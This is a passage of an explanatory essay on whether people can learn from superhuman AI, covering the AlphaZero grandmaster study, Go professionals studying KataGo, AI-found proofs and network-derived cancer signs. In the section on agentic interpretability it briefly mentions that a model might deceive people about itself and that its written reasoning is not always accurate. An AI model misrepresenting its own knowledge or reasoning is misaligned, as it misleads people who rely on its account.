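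Humans also know things about chess that AlphaZero did not learn. In one position from the study, AlphaZero forced a draw by pushing a pawn. A grandmaster agreed that the position was drawn, but called the push the worst drawing move in practice, because it gave a human opponent no chance to go wrong. AlphaZero trained only against itself, so its training did not require it to learn how people make mistakes.

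### From a search tree to a vector

AlphaZero has two parts, a network and a search procedure. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses those numbers to explore possible continuations. For any position, it produces one preferred line of moves and many rejected ones.

Schut and colleagues assumed that when the search clearly favoured one line, some idea explained the difference. They also assumed that the network represents the idea as a direction in its activations, so a concept is a vector *v* with one number for each activation in a layer. To find it, they solved this problem:

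minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) for every *t* and *j*

Here *z*⁺(*t*) stands for the activations after *t* moves of the favoured line, and *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) for the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at step *j*. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives each position a score. The favoured line must score at least as high as every rejected line at every step. As with the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, minimising ‖*v*‖₁ pushes most entries in *v* to zero. Where the favoured line seemed to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

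Suppose a layer had only three activations. Along the favoured line they are 3, 1, 5 and then 4, 0, 5, and along a rejected line they are 1, 2, 5 and then 2, 3, 5. The third number never differs, so it doesn't help. The first is higher by 2 at both steps, so a vector that reads only that number separates the lines. The layers that Schut and colleagues searched had 16,384 activations each. (As printed, the problem also has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint. A working version needs an extra condition, such as a minimum margin between the scores.)

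The researchers started from positions in AlphaZero's own games where the final version and an earlier one, rated 75 points lower, preferred different moves. Under the standard rating formula, the stronger side would score about 61% of the points at that gap, though the preprint gives the figure as 68%. AlphaZero probably learned the knowledge behind the better move late in training, when it already played extremely well.

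The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On new positions, the vectors satisfied the constraints 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92% for a standard set of strategic themes, but only 76% for concepts built into another chess engine, Stockfish. Strengthening the vector for a strategic theme also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network was using it. These checks support the method in general, but they can't show that any particular new vector stands for a single idea, because the new vectors have no labels.

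### Keeping what was teachable and new

Each new vector came from the search in one position, so it might be useless in others. Schut and colleagues therefore collected other positions in which the same vector scored the favoured line above a rejected one at every step, and called these prototypes. They then looked for a student, the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

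The student trained on some of the prototypes by adjusting its move probabilities towards the final version's, and was then tested on the rest. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved at that concept much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A student would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training to improve as much as it did in fifty passes through a small set of prototypes.

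This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that almost nothing in AlphaZero can be taught. Some of the discarded concepts may have failed only because no earlier version did poorly enough on them to qualify as a student.

For novelty, they took activations from 17,184 positions in human games and as many from AlphaZero's games. They found the main directions in which each set varies, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on for the human games and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for AlphaZero's, and computed

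novelty = min over β of ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*a*ᵢ‖²

where each sum runs over the first *k* directions. Each half measures how much of *v* remains unexplained after the best attempt to build it from those directions. If the human directions leave 0.30 unexplained and AlphaZero's leave 0.20, the novelty is 0.10. They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed a further 27.1%. Of every 1,000 vectors, 17 or 18 survived both filters.

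### Four grandmasters, 103 answers

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all won world championships, though not all in the same form of chess. Each worked at home on a different set of three or four concepts. They first had two hours to solve four puzzles per concept. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles. Finally, they had two hours to solve about four new puzzles per concept. A player with 12 puzzles had about ten minutes to solve each one and five minutes to study each answer.

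An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments gave the wrong reasons for the move. The preprint reports only percentages, but the published article gives the counts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 38% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 22% |
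| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 15% |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 29% |

AlphaZero scores 100% because its moves were the answer key. As a group, the grandmasters rose from 25% to 47%, closing 22 of the 75 percentage points between them and AlphaZero, or about 29% of the gap.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which can't be right for that split. Even if the changes varied in size as little as possible, the standard error would be about 0.32. The average is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure. The 13 results also come from only four grandmasters.

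The missing control group is a bigger problem. A grandmaster who studies AlphaZero's lines for an hour could learn to look for quiet, odd-looking moves in general without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that players at this level routinely search for unobvious ideas anyway. That is reasonable, but their own experiment with networks shows why a control matters. Student networks trained on random positions also improved, though less, and those trained on one concept also got better at random positions. A second group of grandmasters studying random AlphaZero positions would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

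The players also solved different puzzles before and after the lesson. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the two rounds at random, so the later ones shouldn't have been easier on average. But with four puzzles per concept, one unusually hard puzzle makes a large difference to the score.

It is also unclear how much the score measures chess skill. Schut and colleagues chose not to require that AlphaZero's move be much better than the alternatives, because that would have left mostly short tactical puzzles. A grandmaster could therefore play an equally good move and get no credit. In the preprint, they acknowledge that one puzzle, a drawn position in which White had many other reasonable moves, wasn't informative for humans. Nobody tested whether the players won more games afterwards.

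### The bishop that went to e3 by way of g5

The published article explains one concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned. In one of its puzzles, White has to place a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, where Black can attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The reason appears several moves later in one line of the search.

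In that line, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's other knight then moves to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen. White takes the knight and lets Black capture the queen, giving up 9 points of material for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. With the black pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better. If White instead plays the bishop directly to e3, the pawn stays on h7 and the same sacrifice loses.

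In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that stopped a black knight from advancing and prepared a pawn push in front of White's own king. The grandmaster had wanted to push a pawn on the other side of the board. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, they called the queen move useful and the plan behind it "not natural".

This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. One correct answer was a bishop move that forced a black rook to defend a pawn passively. The other improved a bishop and discouraged White from advancing a pawn.

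It is hard to say what these four moves have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical ideas to achieve long-term aims, often by improving one's pieces and hindering the opponent's plans. That would fit a lot of good chess, and they concede that what the moves share may not be immediately clear. They also looked for known concepts that occur in the same positions, and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. But their full map contained 29% of all possible links, so a link to a familiar concept doesn't narrow the meaning much.

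The preprint also describes a failure, which the main text of the published article leaves out. The concept involved was roughly to value space and active pieces above extra material. Before the lesson, a grandmaster studying a position with White a pawn down found AlphaZero's move, a pawn push beside White's own king, but missed a subtle queen move later in the plan. In a puzzle after the lesson, AlphaZero began advancing a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this but rejected it because a black rook could move to protect Black's extra material. In AlphaZero's line, the pawn keeps advancing, which leaves the rook badly placed and weakens Black's pawns.

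Schut and colleagues suggest that people rank such priorities differently, for example by putting the king's safety first, and might need more examples to learn the concept. The evidence for a failure is about as weak as the evidence for the success, because the grandmaster understood much of the idea before the lesson and was considering the right move afterwards. Elsewhere in the study, too, players in the last phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. The lessons may have helped players think of such moves more than they helped players trust them.

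### Was the knowledge new?

Schut and colleagues have several reasons for thinking so. AlphaZero learned the concepts late in training, and the novelty filter kept only those that fitted its games better than human games. AlphaZero's games also produced more varied activations than human games did. In the last layer of the network's main body, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. World-class players missed most of the moves at first and commented that some ideas were new or unnatural.

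None of this quite shows that people lacked the concepts. A grandmaster may know an idea but avoid it as too risky, so it may not appear in human games. The novelty score may also favour AlphaZero's games, since the vectors came from them. Extra directions in a layer could reflect unusual positions as easily as new ideas.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, raises the more practical objection that strong players often know a concept and see it in a position, but reject the move because they overlook something a few moves later. In the bishop puzzle, whether the move works depends on one pawn at the end of a long sequence of moves. Provoking a pawn weakness with a bishop is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues say themselves, so the grandmaster may have missed the move because of weaker calculation. A missed move is therefore not always evidence of knowledge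 that only the machine has. But weaker calculation doesn't explain the grandmasters' improvement, because nobody gets much better at calculating in an hour.

Schut and colleagues defend a modest claim of novelty, that the concepts combine familiar elements in ways people don't. They point out that any description in ordinary words will make a concept sound familiar, because the words already stand for familiar things. That may be true, but it makes their claim of novelty hard to check. Their method produces no description, so outsiders have to judge novelty from a vector, a set of puzzles and the reactions of four players.

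### A lesson without a statement

The grandmasters never saw a name or label for a concept, and were never told which puzzles belonged together. Schut and colleagues withheld this information deliberately, to avoid the ways a written explanation can go wrong, and relied on the players' ability to pick up patterns from examples. The players apparently learned some of what the researchers had found in the network, although nobody had stated it explicitly. In the work with chick sexers, by contrast, the psychologists' main achievement was an explicit rule that fitted on one sheet.

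AlphaZero's internals therefore determined which positions the players studied, but the players learned from the positions themselves and from AlphaZero's lines. Grandmasters study a chess program's recommended moves every day. Phase 2 differed in that a vector had selected the positions, so it counts as learning from internals only if the vectors picked out real patterns.

The human test can't show how much the vectors contributed. A coach with no access to the network's internals could have chosen positions where AlphaZero and its weaker version disagree, and shown the players the same kind of lines. Nobody compared the two methods on people. The experiments with student networks suggest that the vectors mattered, but those students could adjust their weights over many passes through the examples, while the grandmasters had five minutes per puzzle.

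Because of the filters, the 29% covers only concepts that an earlier AlphaZero could learn from examples. Schut and colleagues also removed positions where AlphaZero's own evaluation looked unreliable. The grandmasters saw nothing from the rest of the network, so the 29% doesn't estimate how much of AlphaZero's total competence people could acquire. That figure would probably be much lower.

The grandmasters' new knowledge also remained tacit. To pass it on, they would have to show a pupil the same sort of positions or work out the rule themselves. The teaching method depended on exceptional players, too. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only experts at the frontier could absorb such concepts, and they say other players might need a different kind of teaching.

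Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for machine concepts, because a long description is awkward to use and a familiar word suggests a meaning the concept may not have. They tried this by training a language model to attach a new word to its own concept of a good answer. A name would let players discuss a concept and combine it with others, but they would still have to learn what it refers to.

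Another proposal is to have the machine explain what it knows. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that would find out what a player already understands, set suitable puzzles and answer questions. This might teach much better than a list of moves, but it is further from microscope AI because the player would rely on the model's account of itself. Kim and colleagues accept that the approach needs a cooperative model and may not suit cases where a model might deceive people.

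Getting a machine to explain good chess in words is still difficult. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested eight language models on explaining why an engine rates one move above another. It also checked whether the ideas in those explanations separated good positions from bad ones in continuations the models hadn't been given. The explanations often relied on surface features of the position. The paper offers a method for finding more reusable ideas, but its test doesn't check whether those ideas match the engine's internal reasoning.

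Nobody seems to have repeated the grandmaster experiment. Later work describes its result more confidently than the published article supports. Hewitt and colleagues write that the concepts were "alien, but learnable", and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) credits the experiment with identifying machine-specific concepts that transfer to humans. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and ask for a larger study.

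The researchers released the puzzles, but AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the players' individual answers are private. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), an experiment on how people take up what a machine discovers, registered its analysis in advance and published its data and the code for training its machine player. Another group could run a chess study just as openly with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and give half the players random positions to study.

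## Learning from outputs instead: Go moves and machine-written proofs

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had an hour to learn from the machine. Professional Go players have had almost ten years with programs that easily beat them. They learn from a program's outputs, which are the moves it recommends and how highly it rates them. The more people can learn this way, the less they stand to gain from studying the program's internals.

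In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and compete for territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, but the public couldn't use it. The first program of that strength that anyone could download was a version of Leela released in February 2017. Free successors such as Leela Zero and KataGo followed. Professionals may not consult a program during a game, so any improvement in their play must come from what they learned beforehand.

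### Scoring a professional's moves

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019 through Leela Zero. The program estimates the chance of winning after any move, so they could calculate for each player

move quality = average of (chance of winning after the player's move − chance of winning after the program's best move)

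A player who always picked the program's favourite move would score 0. Before February 2017, professionals averaged 2.47 percentage points below that. Afterwards the gap shrank by an average of 0.756 points, or about 31% (0.756 / 2.47). At its largest the gain was about 1.3 points, roughly half the gap. The similarity to the grandmasters' 29% is a coincidence, because that figure comes from chess puzzles after a short lesson, while the 31% comes from the openings of real Go games over nearly three years.

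Players learned from Leela Zero and were also scored by it, so they might have scored better just by imitating the moves it favors. The game results make it unlikely that imitation explains all of the improvement. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and their winning rate against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. After allowing for other differences, Choi and colleagues put that rise at 2.4 percentage points. They also found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, so practice against a computer was not enough. No group of professionals went without the strong programs, so a clean comparison is impossible, but move quality had been flat before those programs arrived.

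Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used the Go program KataGo to score 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They found that the quality of moves changed little until 2016, then rose sharply. The essayist Henrik Karlsson first took their graph to mean that the weakest professionals had overtaken the best players of the past. He later corrected this, because the band on the graph shows uncertainty about the average, not the spread of players.

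The top players, who had nobody better to learn from before 2017, gained almost as much as weak ones. Choi and colleagues report improvements of up to 44.8% in the top tenth of players and up to 49.3% in the bottom two tenths.

Watching AlphaGo win seems to have taught professionals little, since their move quality hardly changed in the eleven months between Lee's defeat and Leela's release. With Leela, they could enter any position and see several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and a likely continuation. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who described how he uses KataGo. The program doesn't explain its evaluations, but Morse can test as many moves as he likes. He might guess that a different move would score half a point better, find that it scores three points worse, and try to work out why.

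### Openings learned by heart

Some of what players learned was certainly memorised. Go players use standard corner sequences called joseki, which they refined over centuries. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked the first eight moves in each corner. The sequence that became most popular had almost never appeared before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7%. The combined share of the four most common sequences rose from 8–13% to 37%. Players also spent less time on these moves during games and more on later moves, as you would expect if they had prepared the openings at home.

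Shin and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain all of the improvement. They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and the rest had still improved. Moves made just after an opponent departed from the program's line had improved too. So had moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have diverged from every earlier game by move 21.

These tests don't fully rule out memorisation. A player could have memorised the program's second choice, or the first choice of a different program. A board can also be new as a whole while each corner holds a familiar pattern, so a player on move 30 may still be playing from memory.

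The later stages of the game are a better test of understanding, but the evidence there is thin. Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves. Choi and colleagues went up to move 180 and found that the extra improvement among younger players averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over all 180. If there had been none after move 30, the longer average would have been 0.203 × 30/180, or 0.034. The extra improvement therefore continued after the opening, but at about 0.02 points per move, a tenth of the earlier figure. These figures understate the total improvement because they compare younger players with older ones, who were learning too. The measure also becomes less sensitive once one side is clearly winning, because even a bad move then barely changes the chance of winning.

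In *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, the Go teacher Ashe takes the pessimistic view that all the improvement comes before move 60 and consists of copied moves. Ashe taught at an online school where, by their estimate, about half the students had cheated with a program in at least one game, though the games were unrated and had no prizes. These students felt they were still making the decisions. Ashe thinks that people who review their games with a program make a similar mistake. Each recommended move looks natural once they have seen it, so they never find out they couldn't have produced it.

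That is mainly a warning about amateurs. Morse thinks top players now memorise fewer exact sequences and rely more on general principles of the opening, such as when to abandon a corner and play elsewhere. This would fit the improvement in moves 21 to 50. Professionals probably learned a good deal about openings, some of it general enough to use in new positions, and much less about the rest of the game.

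### Two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Morse values at about 18.5 points. Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He therefore gave up about 14 points of his head start in the second game and 7 in the third. The Yangcheng Evening News, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse adds that the organisers had turned down the settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games.

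The result was still impressive, given that another strong program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap, according to Morse. Nobody played such a match with KataGo before players began studying with these programs, so we can't say how far the gap between players and programs has narrowed. Choi and colleagues say top players still have essentially no chance in an even game.

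Memorisation helped Shin in the second game. He chose a long and notoriously complicated joseki and played it perfectly because he had studied KataGo's answers to it. The joseki filled a whole corner, which left less of the board on which he could lose his lead.

Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo at reading, or working out sequences of moves in advance, but worse at judging the positions at the end of those sequences. He might see two ways to stay seven or eight points ahead and be unable to tell which was safer. This is one commentator's opinion, but it is plausible, because KataGo's network combines hundreds of intermediate values into its estimate of who is winning, and players see only the estimate. After almost ten years of seeing such estimates, the best player in the world still can't match their accuracy.

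### Proofs that people can rewrite

A model that writes a proof states the reasons for its result explicitly, whereas a Go program recommends a move without explaining it. In autumn 2026, AI models settled several famous open problems, and people understood some of the results very quickly.

One proof concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that for some fixed δ above zero, no algorithm can solve every case in 2ᵟⁿ steps. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October. So for any δ above zero, however small, some algorithm solves every large enough case in fewer than 2ᵟⁿ steps. Many results about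 the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis, and they lost that support.

The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's October 2026 post *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also published a refutation that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

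A month later Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. In his November 2026 post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson quotes them as saying the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

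The history of this problem shows that people can have an answer without fully understanding it. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a spanning tree algorithm and proved that no algorithm that works by comparing the costs of links could beat it by more than a constant factor. But they couldn't determine how fast it was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, as the standard version of the problem requires, then theirs has always run in linear time. For over twenty years, people had a procedure they could run and trust without knowing whether it ran in linear time. They wanted the result mainly for the understanding. The practical gain is tiny, because older methods were already within a small factor of linear time for any network that could exist.

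Rewriting a proof is better evidence of understanding than repeating it, because someone who can shorten an argument usually knows which steps it needs. This evidence isn't conclusive, since researchers may also have used AI to simplify the proofs, and Aaronson says such use has become standard. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who studied these proofs can now solve related problems without help, so we can't calculate what share of the gap was closed.

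People also have limited attention, and a proof that nobody has time to read adds a true statement to the literature but little to what people know how to do. In a post of 25 November, Aaronson discussed a proof by Yupan Liu, written with AI assistance, that settled a question about quantum interactive proofs. He thought it would have been one of the top results of 2025, but he had almost forgotten it within days of its appearance.

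### Correct, but not understood

Mathematicians were arguing about this long before AI could write proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to understand why it was true and couldn't learn that from the computer's check.

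Thurston had seen the same thing happen with his own work. In the 1970s he proved a series of powerful theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field. He blamed this partly on papers that relied on insights most readers didn't share. He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when, as he put it, "More than the knowledge, people want personal understanding." His proofs were explicit, but they left out much of how he thought about foliations. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching people his way of thinking.

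Some proofs are too long for anyone to learn from. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that if you colour each whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, there will always be three numbers of the same colour that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The proof was about 200 terabytes, more than ten times the size of the seven-piece chess tables. Every step is explicit and a computer can check them all, but the proof, like the tables, is far outside Michie's human window.

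People can still learn a lot from checking a proof by computer if they translate the proof themselves. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking the proof of a theorem by him and Dustin Clausen, because he wasn't certain it was right. Johan Commelin and other volunteers translated the proof into Lean by hand. Six months later they had checked the hardest part, and Scholze wrote that he had learned from the process what made his argument work. Commelin had also found a simpler replacement for one of the proof's advanced ingredients.

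AI can now do this translation, so people may miss what they would have learned by doing it themselves. In October 2026 dozens of AI agents, directed by staff at the company Axiom Math, produced a computer-checked version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to about 15,000 pages. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the agents took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Mathematicians can now be surer that the classification is correct, but the check doesn't make the 15,000 pages any easier to understand. No volunteers spent months on the details, as they had with Scholze's theorem.

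### What people can't get by asking

Learning from outputs works best when people can ask a precise question and check or use the answer. Go players learned which opening moves are good, and computer scientists learned new algorithms, without anyone examining a network's internals. Researchers who want to show that microscope AI adds something should therefore compare it with letting people study the same model's answers for the same amount of time.

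A proof usually leaves out how its author found it, which attempts failed and why one idea looked more promising than another. Clancey found the same kind of gap in MYCIN's rules, and called the missing part strategy. Khanna and colleagues could clarify an argument the model had found, but that doesn't mean they could find the next one. A model's written working may reveal some of its strategy, although such accounts are not always accurate. Researchers could in principle learn more by studying the model's internals, and could learn what goes into KataGo's estimate of a position in the same way. KataGo is open source, so anyone could try, but nobody seems to have shown that Go players improve by learning what researchers find inside it.

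People also have to know what to ask. Computer scientists had sought a faster spanning tree algorithm for decades, and Go players can query any position they like. But if a model has learned a regularity that nobody suspects, no one will ask about it. Someone might notice the pattern in the model's answers, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with Carlson's circled pictures. Otherwise, researchers will find it only by looking inside the model.

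## Three medical signs found inside trained networks

Networks trained on hospital archives can sometimes predict things that doctors can't, which suggests that the images or samples contain signs nobody has noticed. Three teams have tried to work out what such networks rely on and turn it into something usable without the network.

Medical data is messier than the chess games AlphaZero learned from, which followed the rules exactly. A medical network also learns from blurred slides, different cameras and the habits of particular clinics, so a pattern that researchers find with its help may be a sign of disease or an artefact of how people collected the data. The teams dealt with this mainly by testing their findings on new data.

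### Cancer cells beside fat

Patients with the same stage of colorectal cancer can have very different outcomes, and doctors want to know who most needs chemotherapy. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a network to predict which patients would die of the disease (*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, 2021). They developed it on 3,652 cases from an archive in Graz, Austria. All were stage II, where the cancer has grown into the outer layers of the bowel wall or beyond, or stage III, where it has reached nearby lymph nodes. The network was given images of tumour tissue and the patients' survival records, but no list of features to look for.

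On two further groups of patients from the same archive, the network had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.70 and 0.69. The AUROC is the chance that the network gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died of the cancer within five years than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These results are modest, but nine standard clinical features, such as age and tumour grade, reached only about 0.68. Combining them with the network gave 0.73 and 0.72.

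To find out what the network's scores depended on, the researchers tried to predict them from the nine clinical features, which explained only 18% of the variance. They then used a second network that converts small patches of an image into lists of numbers, with similar-looking patches getting similar lists. They sorted the patches into 200 clusters and measured how much of each patient's tumour fell into each cluster. Adjusted for the larger number of features, the clusters explained 73% of the variance in one group of patients and 80% in the other. Ten of the clusters alone explained about 60%.

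Three pathologists described sample patches from those ten clusters. In the cluster most strongly linked to high risk, small clumps of abnormal tumour cells lay beside a lot of fat. The researchers called this the tumor adipose feature, or TAF. The survival network gave TAF patches an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest cluster.

Only part of this finding came from a network's internals. The clusters came from the image-similarity network's activations, but the researchers used only the survival network's output scores and did not examine how it represented fat. The method still gave them a visual category they hadn't specified in advance.

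TAF also retained most of the survival network's predictive power. A computer's measurement of how much TAF each patient had, used alone, gave an AUROC of 0.66 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. The network's AUROC was 0.198 and 0.186 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and TAF alone kept 81% and 98% of that advantage.

A computer measured the TAF in that comparison, so the researchers also checked whether people could recognise it. They showed 200 patches to two pathologists and three non-pathologists. The pathologists identified TAF with 87% and 90.5% accuracy, and the non-pathologists scored between 90% and 95.5%.

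### Two pathologists in Monza

Judging a patient is harder than recognising a patch, because a patient's tumour may fill many slides. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) therefore tested two pathologists on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. The pathologists had 8 and 12 years of experience with this kind of tissue. To prepare, they studied and discussed the example patches from Graz, viewed TAF at different magnifications, and practised on a set of archived cases.

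The pathologists then examined every tumour slide under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. Each independently classified TAF as absent, in one place, in several places or widespread, and they settled disagreements together. The plan was to count TAF as present if it was in several places or widespread.

After adjustment for stage, patients with TAF died from any cause at about one and a half times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 1.55, 95% interval 1.07 to 2.25). For death from the cancer itself, the hazard ratio was 1.86, but the 95% interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62, so chance could explain it. Only 36 patients had the cancer recorded as their cause of death.

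The effect came entirely from the widespread cases. Compared with patients who had no TAF, those with widespread TAF had a hazard ratio of 1.87, those with TAF in several places had a ratio of 1.00, and those with TAF in one place had a ratio of 0.91. Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%).

The pathologists initially chose the same one of the four categories in 72% of cases. They agreed 90% of the time on whether TAF was widespread, but two people who mostly answer "no" will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

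κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.69 here, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. L'Imperio and colleagues report kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary slides for lymphovascular invasion, a sign that pathologists already look for in these tumours. Two people at one hospital are a small sample, but they learned TAF well enough to use it.

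The share of the gap they closed can't be calculated, because the study didn't compare them with the survival network on the same patients.

### The same sign, found by looking

In the year the Google team published TAF, German pathologists described almost the same sign without using a network. They called it SARIFA, short for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, at its advancing edge, at least one tumour gland or a group of five tumour cells touches fat cells with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* calls TAF "very similar but not identical".

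Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked the overlap by going through the published TAF patches. SARIFA was present in 117 of the 175 TAF patches (67%), including the 25 most typical, and in none of the 125 patches without TAF. Most of the TAF patches without SARIFA had tumour cells near fat but not touching it.

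The human definition may be the better one. Reitsam and colleagues found TAF in about a third of 138 tumours without SARIFA. The patients with TAF did no worse than the rest, which suggests that direct contact is what matters. But with only about 45 such patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

SARIFA also has much more evidence behind it. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA) predicts adverse outcome* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from several countries. The hazard ratio was 1.77 for death from the cancer, based on 5,932 patients, and 1.53 for death from any cause, based on 4,545. All the studies were retrospective, and some of the reviewers had helped to develop SARIFA. Puzzlingly, a single point of contact makes a tumour SARIFA-positive, but TAF in only one place carried no extra risk in Monza.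 The Monza group had only 26 such patients, and in some of them the tumour cells may not have touched the fat.

A network trained to predict whether the cancer would spread to lymph nodes led to a similar feature. In *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, the strongest cluster contained fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells. The match is looser, since Reitsam and colleagues found SARIFA in only 11 of 35 sample patches.

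Pathologists had been looking at these slides for decades, and a group of them noticed the contact with fat at about the same time as TAF was found in the network. Because people found much the same sign independently, TAF is unlikely to be an accident of one network or one archive. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that networks contain medical knowledge people couldn't get otherwise.

### Fourteen guesses about male and female eyes

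A photograph of the retina shows blood vessels branching out from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists can't tell from it whether the patient is male or female, but networks can. Doctors have little use for this ability because they can ask the patient. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, chose this task because the labels are easy to get and because doctors start with no skill at it, so any skill they show afterwards must be new.

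The team trained a network on about 3,300 photographs and used two methods to see what it relied on. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that most influenced the network's answer, mainly highlighted the optic disc and the vessels. In feature visualisation, a program gradually alters a photograph until the network classifies it more strongly as male or female. In the "male" versions, thick tubes that looked like extra vessels appeared, and the edge of the optic disc became sharper.

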